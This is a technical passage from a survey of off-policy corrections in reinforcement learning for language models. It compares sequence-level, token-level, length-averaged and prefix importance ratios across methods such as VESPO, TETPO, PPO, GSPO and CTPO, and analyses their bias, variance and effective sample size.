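Q(y) ∝ μ(y) φ(w(y))

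Q is the target policy when φ(w) = w and the behaviour policy when φ(w) = 1. Capping the weight at c makes Q proportional to the smaller of π(y) and c μ(y). One can therefore choose Q first and derive φ from it.

Their method, VESPO, looks for the Q that minimises

KL(Q ‖ μ) − α E over Q of log w, subject to E over Q of w ≤ C

The first term keeps Q close to the available data. The second draws it towards responses that the target policy favours, with α setting the strength. The constraint limits the variance, because when Q is close to π, the average of w under Q is close to the second moment of w under μ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

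log Q = log μ + α log w − λw + constant

where λ reflects how tightly the constraint binds. It follows that φ(w) = w^α e^(−λw). The power makes responses with small ratios count less, and the exponential suppresses those with large ratios.

In practice, Shen and colleagues use the form w^a e^(b(1−w)), which equals 1 at w = 1. They set a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with a positive advantage, and a = 3 and b = 2 for those with a negative one. The next table compares the resulting weights with those of TOPR. "Good" means a positive reward or advantage, and "bad" means a negative one.

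| Sequence ratio | TOPR, good | TOPR, bad | VESPO, good | VESPO, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.00000005 | 0.0004 |

VESPO's weight never exceeds about 1.24, so no single response can dominate a batch through its weight alone. At a ratio of 8, the weight is so close to zero that the response is nearly masked out. For good responses, the weight starts to fall before the ratio reaches 1. A good response that has doubled in probability gets a fifth of its original weight, whereas its exact importance weight would be 2. VESPO therefore stops reinforcing what the model has already learned, which may well help stability but moves the estimate away from the target policy's average.

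The derivation determines the shape of the curve but not the constants, which Shen and colleagues chose by experiment. They used different constants for good and bad responses, so the two groups correspond to two different distributions Q. The curve limits large weights but makes small ones even smaller. With σ = 0.05 and 10,000 tokens, the constants for good responses give an ESS of less than 2% of the batch.

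### Setting the correction by the effective sample size

The methods described so far use the same cap or curve for every batch. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the correction to how uneven the weights are. It replaces each weight w with w^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 keeps the exact weights, and α = 0 makes them all equal.

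For each prompt, TETPO finds the largest α that keeps the ESS of the group of responses at or above a chosen share of the group size. The experiments use groups of eight and a share of 85%. Because the ESS never rises as α increases, TETPO can find α by bisection. It then divides the weights by their group average.

For the four responses from the first example, an ESS of 85% is 3.4, which requires an exponent of about 0.23. Response D then has 43% of the weight instead of 90%, and the estimated score is 0.52, between the self-normalised estimate of 0.25 for the target policy and the behaviour policy's average of 0.625.

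The tempered weights are the exact weights for a bridge policy proportional to π^α μ^(1−α). As the gap between the target and behaviour policies widens, holding the ESS fixed requires a smaller α, which keeps the bridge proportionally closer to the behaviour policy. In the lognormal approximation with σ = 0.05, an ESS of 85% requires an α of about 0.25 at 1,000 tokens and 0.08 at 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, the bridge's KL divergence from the target is still 84% as large as the behaviour policy's.

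Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues stress that tempering never gives a response a weight of zero. TETPO then applies the clipping rule of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which can still remove a response's contribution. For instance, a good response has no effect on the update if its weight is above 1.2 after averaging. The researchers acknowledge that they have not worked out the bias from choosing the exponent with the same small group of responses it is applied to. Their weights are also approximate, because they discarded unlikely tokens during sampling and did not record how this changed the probabilities.

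### Smaller steps and a better baseline

VCPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, reduces the damage from uneven weights in two ways that do not alter the weights themselves. The first is to lower the learning rate when the ESS falls:

η_eff = η × √(r_off / r_on)

Here r_off is the ESS of the current batch divided by its size, and r_on is the same ratio for fresh responses. If r_on is 1 and the ESS falls to a quarter of the batch size, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a common rule for Adam-type optimisers, which raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. VCPO also caps the weights at 8 in the update, but it computes the ESS from the uncapped weights, so the cap cannot raise the ESS of a bad batch.

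The second change is to the baseline. For an update that multiplies each response's gradient gᵢ by wᵢ(Rᵢ − b), Huang and colleagues look for the constant b with the lowest variance. With exact weights the expected gradient does not depend on b, so this means minimising the average of w²(R − b)²‖g‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

The baseline is an average reward that counts responses more heavily the more they could disturb the update. In the four-response example, with gradients of equal size, it is 0.203 instead of the plain average of 0.625. Response D's reward of 0.2 is close to this baseline, so its coefficient in the update, wᵢ(Rᵢ − b), changes from −3.06 to −0.02.

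That greatly reduces variance, but it also removes nearly all the information the batch provides about response D. The derivation treats b as fixed, but in practice b is computed from the same batch. When one response dominates, b almost equals that response's reward and cancels it. Capping the weights adds a further bias, because the expected gradient then depends on b. Computing the baseline takes fairly little extra time. The software accumulates Σ wᵢRᵢgᵢ and Σ wᵢgᵢ in a single pass and combines them once b is available, which made each training step about 19% slower in their test.

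Smaller steps help most when only some batches have a low ESS, since training then slows only for those batches. If the ESS is low in every batch, smaller steps merely slow learning. The inequality at the start of this section implies that, when noise dominates, the best possible progress per update falls in proportion to the ESS. A smaller step avoids harm from the noise but cannot recover the missing information. Huang and colleagues found that fixing the learning rate at a tenth of its usual value made training more stable, but slowed it and reduced final accuracy.

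Smaller updates also help indirectly by keeping successive versions of the model closer together, which makes the weights of stale responses more even. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, report that gradient noise and the mismatch between training and generating software increase together during training, and they propose a learning-rate schedule to remedy this. However, lowering the learning rate does not reduce the mismatch if it is a constant numerical gap.

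VCPO's adjustment also has a limit, because the ESS of a sample cannot fall below 1. With 512 responses and r_on = 1, the learning rate never drops below about 4% of its normal value, even if a single response determines the whole direction of the update.

### The bias that remains

One objection to all these methods is that they give up unbiasedness, which was the reason for using the sequence ratio. Capped, masked, reshaped and tempered weights all give biased estimates, and VCPO uses a cap too.

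Those who favour sequence ratios reply that developers can see and adjust this bias. Raising the cap, or TETPO's exponent, moves the estimate towards the exact one but increases variance, which the ESS helps to measure. Shen and colleagues add that any single weight per response still corresponds to an average over some distribution of whole responses, which is generally not true of separate weights for each token. Token-level weights also leave out how a change at one token affects the importance of the others. For these reasons, Li and Liu accept some bias and consider a capped sequence ratio a better compromise than either the exact ratio or token-level weights.

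This reply is convincing when the weights are moderately uneven. With σ = 0.02 and 1,000 tokens, a cap of 8 changes almost nothing and still guards against a rare numerical fault. The reply is much weaker for long responses with a larger mismatch. With σ = 0.05 and 10,000 tokens, the same cap removes 97% of the average weight, and a cap high enough to avoid this would bring back the original variance.

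The available guarantees do not resolve this question either. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference in average reward between TETPO's bridge policy and the target. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true difference cannot exceed 1, but in the lognormal approximation with σ = 0.05 the limit is already about 1.7 at 1,000 tokens, so it rules out no possible difference at that length.

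## Weighting each token by its own ratio

PPO and GRPO, the standard algorithms for reinforcement learning of language models, do not use the sequence ratio. They multiply each token's term in the gradient by that token's ratio alone:

Σ over t of ρₜ Â ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here Â is the estimated advantage, usually the same for every token in a response. If a hundred tokens each have a ratio of 1.02, their sequence ratio is 7.2, but this sum weights each term by only 1.02. The weights therefore do not become more uneven as responses get longer. But the estimate is biased, because the weighted terms no longer average to the gradient for the target policy.

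### The clipped objective

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which also limits how far an update can move each token's probability. For each token, it maximises

min(ρₜ Â, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest end of the band, and ε is typically 0.2. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps this rule but drops the separate network that PPO trains to estimate advantages, using the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline instead.

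If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that point the clipped term is the smaller of the two, and since it is constant, the gradient is zero. If the ratio is below 1 − ε, the unclipped term is smaller and the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the ratio is below 1 − ε, but above 1 + ε it still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only for tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. It has no effect on the first update with fresh responses, when every ratio is 1 apart from engine mismatch. It also does not keep ratios between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, since all tokens share the same parameters and the gradients of other tokens can move a ratio further.

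When the advantage is negative, the weight has no upper limit. Li and colleagues object that a numerical fault like the earlier one, with a token ratio of 900, then enters the update at full size.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the clipping band. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. This distance equals half the average of |ρ − 1|, so PPO in effect estimates it from a single sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio of 0.81 is still inside the band. Their alternative,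 DPPO, masks tokens using an estimate of the distance instead of the ratio.

### Capping the weight but keeping the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes how clipping can hinder learning. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the base model rarely produced them. Because their probabilities were low, a single update could push their ratios out of the band. MiniMax ran 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so clipping could exclude these words from most of those rounds.

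MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the token ratio and treats the result as a constant weight on the gradient of log π, so every token still contributes. The table compares the two rules for ε = 0.2 and an illustrative CISPO cap of 2.

| Advantage | Token ratio | Weight in PPO and GRPO | Weight in CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 2 |
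| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 | 2 |

*MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that the cap adds a slight bias. MiniMax still used CISPO for its next models, with an upper cap and no lower limit except zero, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). However, CISPO limits the weight of each term but not how far the policy moves, since every update again pushes up the probability of a token from a good response. Qi and colleagues object to it for this reason.

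### Masking until the average is small enough

In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) studied which tokens clipping removes when responses are at least 256 updates old. Among 90 million training tokens, those with ratios far from 1 tended to be ones where the model had spread its probability over many candidates. The researchers consider these tokens the most informative, but also the main source of instability.

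The M2PO method therefore masks as few tokens as possible. It averages (log ρ)² over the tokens whose probability has moved in the direction the advantage favours, which are the only ones PPO could clip. While the average is above 0.04, M2PO masks the token with the largest value and recomputes the average. Squaring stops positive and negative log-ratios from cancelling, which would make two very different policies look close. In one comparison, M2PO masked 0.06% of tokens, against 1.22% for GRPO's clipping.

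The limit of 0.04 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 20%, similar to PPO's band, but it applies to an average over tokens. Suppose 999 tokens have log-ratios of 0.05 and one token has a ratio of 20. The average squared log-ratio is about 0.011, so M2PO keeps that token with its full weight of 20. The researchers prove that if all ratios lie between 1/R and R, the chi-squared divergence is at most R² times the average. With R = 20 and an average of 0.04, this bound is 16, which is too loose to restrict the divergence much.

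The limit also does not keep the sequence ratio under control. If the log-ratios in a 1,000-token response varied independently with an average square of 0.04, the variance of log w would be about 40. The exact sequence weights would be useless, so M2PO relies entirely on token weights being an adequate substitute.

### The first-order argument

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, explain when they are. Write each token ratio as 1 + dₜ. The sequence ratio is then

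w = (1 + d₁)(1 + d₂) … (1 + d_T) = 1 + Σ dₜ + Σ dᵢdⱼ + …

If the deviations dₜ are small, their products are even smaller, and dropping those products leaves w ≈ 1 + Σ dₜ. The exact objective is the average of wR over sampled responses. Replacing w with this approximation and differentiating gives the token-weighted gradient, because the gradient of a token ratio is ρₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). When the two policies are identical, the exact and approximate gradients are equal.

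By this argument, the ratios have to include engine mismatch, which the original forms of GRPO and CISPO leave out. The argument also counts against dividing each response's sum by its length, as GRPO does, because this gives tokens in short responses more influence and the result no longer approximates the gradient of the average reward.

However, the approximation can fail even when each dₜ is small, because a response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 products of pairs alone. If a hundred ratios are all 1.02, their product is 7.2, but the approximation gives 3. With a thousand such ratios, the product is about 400 million, but the approximation gives 21. Deviations in both directions partly cancel, so the next table uses the lognormal approximation from earlier.

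| σ per token | Tokens | Variance of w | Variance of 1 + Σ dₜ | Root-mean-square size of the neglected terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 54 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 11 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 25 | 270,000 |

In the first row, the approximation captures most of the variation in the weights. In the second, it misses more than 90% of the variation and gives about 31% of responses a negative weight, which is impossible for a true ratio. These figures don't measure the error in the average reward, because the neglected terms average zero and cause an error only to the extent that they are correlated with the reward. Much of the size of these terms also comes from rare responses.

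The gradient is less accurate than the objective. In the exact gradient, every token's term is weighted by w, which is about 1 plus the sum of all the deviations in the response. The token-weighted version uses only 1 + dₜ, which omits the other tokens' deviations. With σ = 0.02 and 1,000 tokens, the omitted sum is typically about 0.6 in size, while dₜ is about 0.02.

### What the token ratio leaves out

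The token ratio corrects the probability of the next token given the preceding text, but it does not correct for that text having come from another policy. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) likewise describes the uncapped ratio as a correction to the next action at a sampled history.

In the earlier example, the two models differ only in how often they refuse, which is once in a thousand tries for the behaviour policy and half the time for the target. The first token of a refusal has a ratio of 500, and every later token has a ratio of 1. About ten of 10,000 sampled responses are refusals, so if all responses are equally long, the later tokens of refusals get about 0.1% of the total weight, whereas they would make up half of the target's own output. Training therefore teaches the model very little about how to word a refusal, even though it now refuses half the time. The sequence ratio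 would give the right proportions on average, but ten responses would then carry half the weight.

The token ratio also doesn't account for what comes after the token. Suppose an older model usually failed when it began a proof by contradiction, while the current model usually succeeds. The opening words receive a low reward in the old responses, and their ratios don't reflect the improvement in the rest of the proof.

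Qi and colleagues give an exact formula for the resulting error. The true change in average reward is the change that the token objective predicts minus

E over μ of R Σ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂ … ρ_T)

A token therefore contributes to the error only if its own ratio and the product of the later ratios both differ from 1. The last token contributes nothing because no ratios come after it. For a two-token response, the error is the average of −R d₁d₂, the product that the first-order argument drops.

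### Bounds on the error

Li and Liu show that the bias of token weights is at most on the order of T²Δ, where Δ is the largest divergence between the policies at any token. They consider this bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent updates, which developers can keep small by clipping, but not when much of the difference comes from engine mismatch or from changes in which experts process a token.

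The limit grows with the square of the length because differences in the preceding text add up. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policies at any token. By token t, the distributions of the preceding text can differ by up to (t − 1)D, and the change of policy at that token can shift the expected reward by up to 2D. Combining the two and summing over all positions gives a limit of 2T(T − 1)D². Li and colleagues, whose method drops a whole response if the policies differ too much at any token, derive tighter limits by treating the preceding text differently. The table again uses their example of 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL divergence of δ = 0.0001.

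| Growth with length | How the bound treats the preceding text | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T² | Total variation adds up token by token | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| T^1.5 | KL adds up, and total variation grows with its square root | (4/3) T^1.5 δ | 35 |
| T | One figure, K, for the KL of the whole response | 2T √(δK) | 8.2 |

All three formulas assume that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that δ holds after every text the models could reach. The last formula grows in proportion to length only if K stays fixed as responses get longer. The example sets K at 0.01, so most tokens are far below the maximum. If every token were at the maximum, K would be 0.41 and the bound would be 52, looser than the one above it. Using total variation directly, with the values Li and colleagues assume for it, gives the limit of 4.1 mentioned earlier.

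A bound limits the worst case, so the actual error can be much smaller. In the lognormal approximation, K = 0.01 corresponds to a variance of log w of 0.02. The neglected terms can then change the average reward by less than 0.01, hundreds of times less than the bounds allow. The exact sequence ratios would also work well, with an effective sample size of about 98% of the sample. So the bounds are too loose to guarantee the accuracy of token weights even in a case where the weights would be accurate and developers would hardly need them.

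In their training runs, Li and colleagues used a far looser threshold of 0.05 for the largest KL at a token. At that value, the T^1.5 bound, which then includes caps on the distances, is about 2,600 for 4,096 tokens. Since masking cannot make the bound apply, they recommend masking as a way to discard destructive updates and test the bound's assumption. They suggest checking that at least 70% of responses pass. But longer responses are more likely to fail. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking would drop about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

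Qi and colleagues prove another bound that does not depend on the worst case over texts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the predicted improvement is at most four times the expected sum of the per-token total variation distances over a response. Developers can estimate this bound from their samples, but with σ = 0.02 and 1,000 tokens the bound is about 32.

One way to address these results is to allow smaller policy changes early in a response, where they affect more of what follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a mask called CPPO. It multiplies the divergence at each token by a factor that starts at 1 and declines towards the end, so the policies can differ more on late tokens. CPPO also keeps a running total of the divergence. Once the total reaches the limit for the text so far, CPPO masks any further token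 whose update would push the policies apart. This restrains the accumulated difference, but the weights of the unmasked tokens still don't account for the preceding text.

### Separating the correction from the limit on updates

PPO compares the current policy with an old one for two purposes, as Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out. The ratio corrects for the policy that produced the data, and the band limits how fast the policy changes. The correction requires the behaviour policy, but any recent version can serve for the limit. They call this version the proximal policy, and their objective involves three policies:

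(π_prox / μ) × min(r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â), where r = π / π_prox

Suppose a token in a good response had a probability of 0.10 when an older model wrote it, 0.13 at the start of the current round of updates and 0.14 now. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 1.4, which is above its clipping limit, so the token gets no gradient. In the three-policy form, r is only 1.08, so the token contributes with a weight of 1.3 × 1.08 = 1.4. The clipping limit now applies only to changes made since the round began. In tests on 16 video games, well before the method was used with language models, Hilton and colleagues found little loss in performance until the data were about eight rounds old.

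The clip no longer limits the distance from the behaviour policy, so the first factor can become large. Zheng and colleagues cap their token weights at 5, and Li's documentation gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5.

For language models, the natural proximal policy is the one that the *training* software computes with the parameters that generated the response. The first factor then measures only engine mismatch, and the second measures only staleness. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo et al., 2026) argues that the two need different rules. A numerical discrepancy is an error in either direction, so its mask should be strict and symmetric around 1. The limit on updates should depend on the sign of the advantage and be looser than the mask, because a limit that strict would slow learning.

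### When the old probabilities are missing

This separation requires the training software to process each response with the parameters that generated it. In asynchronous systems, which generate and train at the same time, those parameters may no longer be available when the response arrives, especially if several versions of the model each generated part of it.

Many systems then substitute a later version of the parameters. The two factors still multiply to the correct total ratio, but they no longer separate engine mismatch from staleness. Suppose the generating software gave a token in a good response a probability of 0.100, and the training software would have given it 0.101 with the same parameters. A later version gives it 0.125 and the current one 0.130. The true factors are 1.01 for mismatch and 1.29 for staleness, so the clip should stop the update. With the later version as the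 reference, the factors become 1.25 and 1.04. The clip then doesn't stop the update, and a strict mask on the first factor may drop the token as a numerical fault, even though the two programs agree to within 1%.

Another shortcut is to approximate the missing proximal policy by interpolating between the behaviour policy and the current one. Guan and colleagues show that this only changes the limits on the total ratio. If the proximal probability is the geometric mean of the other two, each factor is the square root of the total ratio, so a clip limit of 1.2 on one factor becomes a limit of 1.44 on the total. The interpolation doesn't show how much of the difference between the behaviour and current policies is numerical. Li's documentation describes a faster mode that uses the behaviour policy as the proximal policy, so a single ratio again has to serve both purposes.

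Guan and colleagues describe three exact remedies. A developer can store every recent version of the model and reload it when needed, run a separate copy to compute the old probabilities, or pause generation before each update and compute them while the old version is still loaded. In their test, storing versions of a 30-billion-parameter model took about 76 gigabytes of memory and 150 extra seconds.

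Guan and colleagues also try an approximation that uses fewer resources, with a moving average of recent parameters as the proximal policy, an idea from Hilton and colleagues. This took 15 gigabytes and 34 seconds. They set the average to lie near the middle of the versions still in use, and reset it to the current parameters when fewer than 90% of tokens pass both the mask and the clip. On agent tasks, the results often came close to those with exact old probabilities. However, Guan and colleagues warn that the average may become unreliable when staleness varies greatly or the gap between versions is extreme.

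## Ratios averaged over the response or accumulated up to each token

Some methods use a compromise between the token ratio and the sequence ratio. GSPO gives the whole response a single weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. CTPO multiplies the token ratios, but only up to the token whose gradient it is weighting.

### The length-averaged ratio

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. For a response of T tokens with sequence ratio w, the length-averaged ratio is

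s = w^(1/T) = exp((log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ + … + log ρ_T) / T)

GSPO applies PPO's clipping rule to this one number. It maximises the average over responses of

min(s Â, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

so clipping keeps or drops a response as a whole. The gradient of a response that it keeps is

s Â × (1/T) Σ over t of ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every token in the response therefore has the same weight. Developers remain divided over this approach. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld among recent models trained with GSPO, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among those trained with GRPO.

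Zheng and colleagues justify GSPO by arguing that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They add that a token ratio relies on a single draw from the next-token distribution, so it cannot correct the mismatch and only adds noise. This second argument is weak because the importance-sampling identity holds on average even for single draws, and the averaging takes place across responses. A sequence ratio also relies on a single draw of each response. The first argument is stronger and resembles Li and Liu's case for the sequence ratio, but it supports using w, not its T-th root. Zheng and colleagues take the root because a few tokens could otherwise change the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping bands.

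### Why the ratio stays near 1

In the lognormal approximation, log w has standard deviation σ√T. Dividing by T gives log s a standard deviation of σ/√T, which is about 0.0016 when σ = 0.05 and T = 1,000. If log w is one standard deviation above the mean for one such response and one below for another, their exact weights are about 1.4 and 0.06, but their length-averaged ratios are 1.0003 and 0.997. The clipping band therefore has to be narrow too. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues used a band from 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and from 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO.

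The T-th root of an importance weight is not itself an importance weight. Multiplying each response by s gives, apart from a constant factor, an average over responses distributed in proportion to

μ(y)^(1 − 1/T) × π(y)^(1/T)

Averaging the ratio over the response gives the same kind of bridge between the two policies as in TETPO, but with an exponent of 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. At 1,000 tokens the exponent is 0.001, whereas TETPO's rule gave about 0.25 for the same mismatch. The estimate is therefore biased, because it describes a policy almost identical to the behaviour policy.

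In the earlier example, the two models differ only in how often they refuse. If responses have 1,000 tokens, a refusal with an exact weight of 500 has a length-averaged ratio of 1.0062, and a non-refusal with an exact weight of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.9993. Refusals make up 0.1% of the sample and still have about 0.1% of the total weight, although the target policy refuses half the time. Both ratios are outside GSPO's band, so clipping drops every refusal with a positive advantage and every non-refusal with a negative advantage. The ratios mainly affect which responses are dropped, since removing s from the gradient but keeping the clipping would change the influence of each remaining response by less than 1%.

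Zheng and colleagues expect GSPO to tolerate numerical differences between the generating and training software because it depends less on individual tokens. GSPO does limit the effect of isolated faults. A single token ratio of 900 changes s by only 0.7% in a 1,000-token response. But an error that always goes in the same direction does not average out. If the software overstates every log-ratio by 0.001, s rises by about 0.001, more than twice the distance from 1 to the upper edge of the band.

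### Bands that treat lengths differently

A fixed band affects long and short responses differently. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured log w for 217,454 responses during training and found that its standard deviation grew roughly as 0.0304√T. The distribution was close to normal within two standard deviations, which supports the lognormal approximation, but its tails were slightly heavier.

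A fixed band on w therefore excludes more long responses than short ones. A fixed band on s does the opposite, because the spread of s shrinks as responses get longer. Mao and colleagues' method, FSPO, keeps the sequence ratio as the weight but widens the band on log w with √T. The table shows the share of responses outside each band, calculated with their value of σ. The first two columns use their assumption that log w averages zero. The next two use a mean of −σ²T/2, which log w must have if the weights average 1.

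| Band on log w | Mean 0, 1,000 tokens | Mean 0, 10,000 tokens | Mean −σ²T/2, 1,000 tokens | Mean −σ²T/2, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band on w: ±0.51 | 60% | 87% | 64% | 96% |
| Fixed band on s, as in GSPO: ±0.0004T | 68% | 19% | 71% | 58% |
| FSPO: ±0.03√T | 32% | 32% | 38% | 71% |

To measure this unfairness, Mao and colleagues divide the share of responses accepted at each length by the overall share, then average half the absolute difference from 1. This error was 0.162 for a fixed band on w, 0.264 for GSPO and 0.037 for FSPO. They prove that a small error helps keep the clipped gradient close in direction to the true gradient, provided that clipping also changes the gradient little among responses of the same length. If clipping changed the gradient at every length by half its size, the best lower bound their theorem could give on the cosine between the clipped and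 true gradients would be 1/3, even with an error of zero.

FSPO's fairness depends on the mean log ratio being near zero, as it was in Mao and colleagues' data. That is surprising, because correctly computed weights with this spread would give a mean of −4.6 at 10,000 tokens, below the band's lower edge of −3. The training software may have recomputed the old probabilities, which would leave engine mismatch out of the ratios. Mao and colleagues set the mean term in their formula to zero but warn that other settings may need a different value. FSPO also keeps much of the sequence ratio's variance. At 10,000 tokens, one response inside the band can have 400 times the weight of another.

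In the last column, nearly all of the 58% outside GSPO's band are below it, where clipping drops only responses with a negative advantage. At that length, GSPO would lose more than half of its bad examples and almost none of its good ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe a similar imbalance, which they attribute to setting the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one. They argue that this imbalance makes answers shorter. Because GSPO's gradient contains a factor of 1/T, a correct short answer raises the probability of each of its tokens more than a correct long one does, so the model learns to be brief if good examples dominate. Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by T, which cancels the factor but doesn't change which responses the band excludes.

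### Masking bad responses that have become unlikely

The company DeepSeek uses the length-averaged ratio only to decide which responses to drop. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training with GRPO's token weights and a mask that removes a response if its advantage is negative and

(1/T) Σ over t of log(μ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) > δ

This condition means s is below e^(−δ). The behaviour probabilities come directly from the generating software, so the mask responds to both staleness and engine mismatch. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead or destabilise it.

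The mask compensates for token weights that stay near 1 even when the whole response has become much less likely. Suppose every token in a bad 1,000-token response has become 0.4% less likely. The sequence ratio is then about 0.02, so an exact correction would give the response almost no weight, but each token keeps a weight of 0.996. Dropping the response is closer to the exact correction. TOPR likewise reduces the weight of bad responses only.

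As with GSPO, the effect of a fixed threshold depends on response length. With σ = 0.05 and an illustrative δ of 0.003, the mask would remove about 13% of bad 1,000-token responses but only 0.02% of bad 10,000-token ones. The threshold corresponds to a sequence ratio of 0.05 for the shorter responses and about 10⁻¹³ for the longer ones.

### Weighting by the past only

The prefix ratio comes from an older idea. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, considered runs that produce a reward after every step. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the total reward by the ratios of all the steps. They argued that the weight on a reward should not depend on what happens after it. Their method, per-decision importance sampling, therefore estimates the average total reward from

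Σ over t of ρ₁ρ₂ … ρₜ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward after step t. The later ratios average 1 whatever happened before, so leaving them out does not change the expected value. Precup and colleagues proved that the estimator is unbiased and converges to the right answer as data accumulate.

Dropping ratios can increase the variance, because the terms of the sum are correlated. Suppose every run earns +1 after its first step and −1 after its second. The total is always zero, so ordinary importance sampling gives zero, but the per-decision estimate is ρ₁ − ρ₁ρ₂, which varies. Liu and colleagues, in their study of the curse of horizon, constructed two-step examples with non-negative rewards in which the per-decision estimator had a variance of 0.245, against 0.12 for the ordinary one. They also proved that per-decision weighting cannot increase the variance if the weights are positively correlated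 with the weighted rewards.

Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a response. Per-decision weighting then multiplies that reward by the full product, exactly as ordinary importance sampling does. The only remaining opportunity to drop ratios is in the policy gradient, which has a separate term for each token:

∇ E over π of R = Σ over t of E over μ of ρ₁ρ₂ … ρₜ A(yₜ) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

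Here A(yₜ) is the advantage of token t, the expected reward after the model writes it minus the expected reward just before. Each term depends only on the first t tokens, so the prefix ratio is enough to correct it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, CTPO, on this result.

They also prove that the prefix ratio has a lower variance than the sequence ratio. Write w as the prefix ratio p times the product q of the later ratios. Since q averages 1 after any prefix,

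Var(w) = Var(p) + E[p² Var(q | prefix)]

and the last term is positive whenever the policies can still differ later in the response. If the chi-squared divergence χ² is the same at every token, the second moment is (1 + χ²)^t instead of (1 + χ²)^T. The proof is about the ratios, though. The gradient adds up many weighted terms, and as in Liu and colleagues' examples, their correlations can matter.

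The benefit also shrinks later in the response. The next table gives the effective sample size of prefix ratios, as a share of the sample, under the lognormal approximation.

| Token position | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last token of a response is weighted by the full sequence ratio. In a 10,000-token response with σ = 0.05, only the first 1,000 tokens have an effective sample size above 8%.

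### What the prefix ratio leaves uncorrected

The gradient formula is unbiased only if A(yₜ) is the advantage under the *target* policy, as Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) specify in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. Like GRPO, CTPO instead gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the final reward. Because the behaviour policy wrote everything after token t, this reward reflects, on average, how well the *behaviour* policy does from that point on. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes an advantage that depends only on the text up to token t, but the final reward also depends on the text after it.

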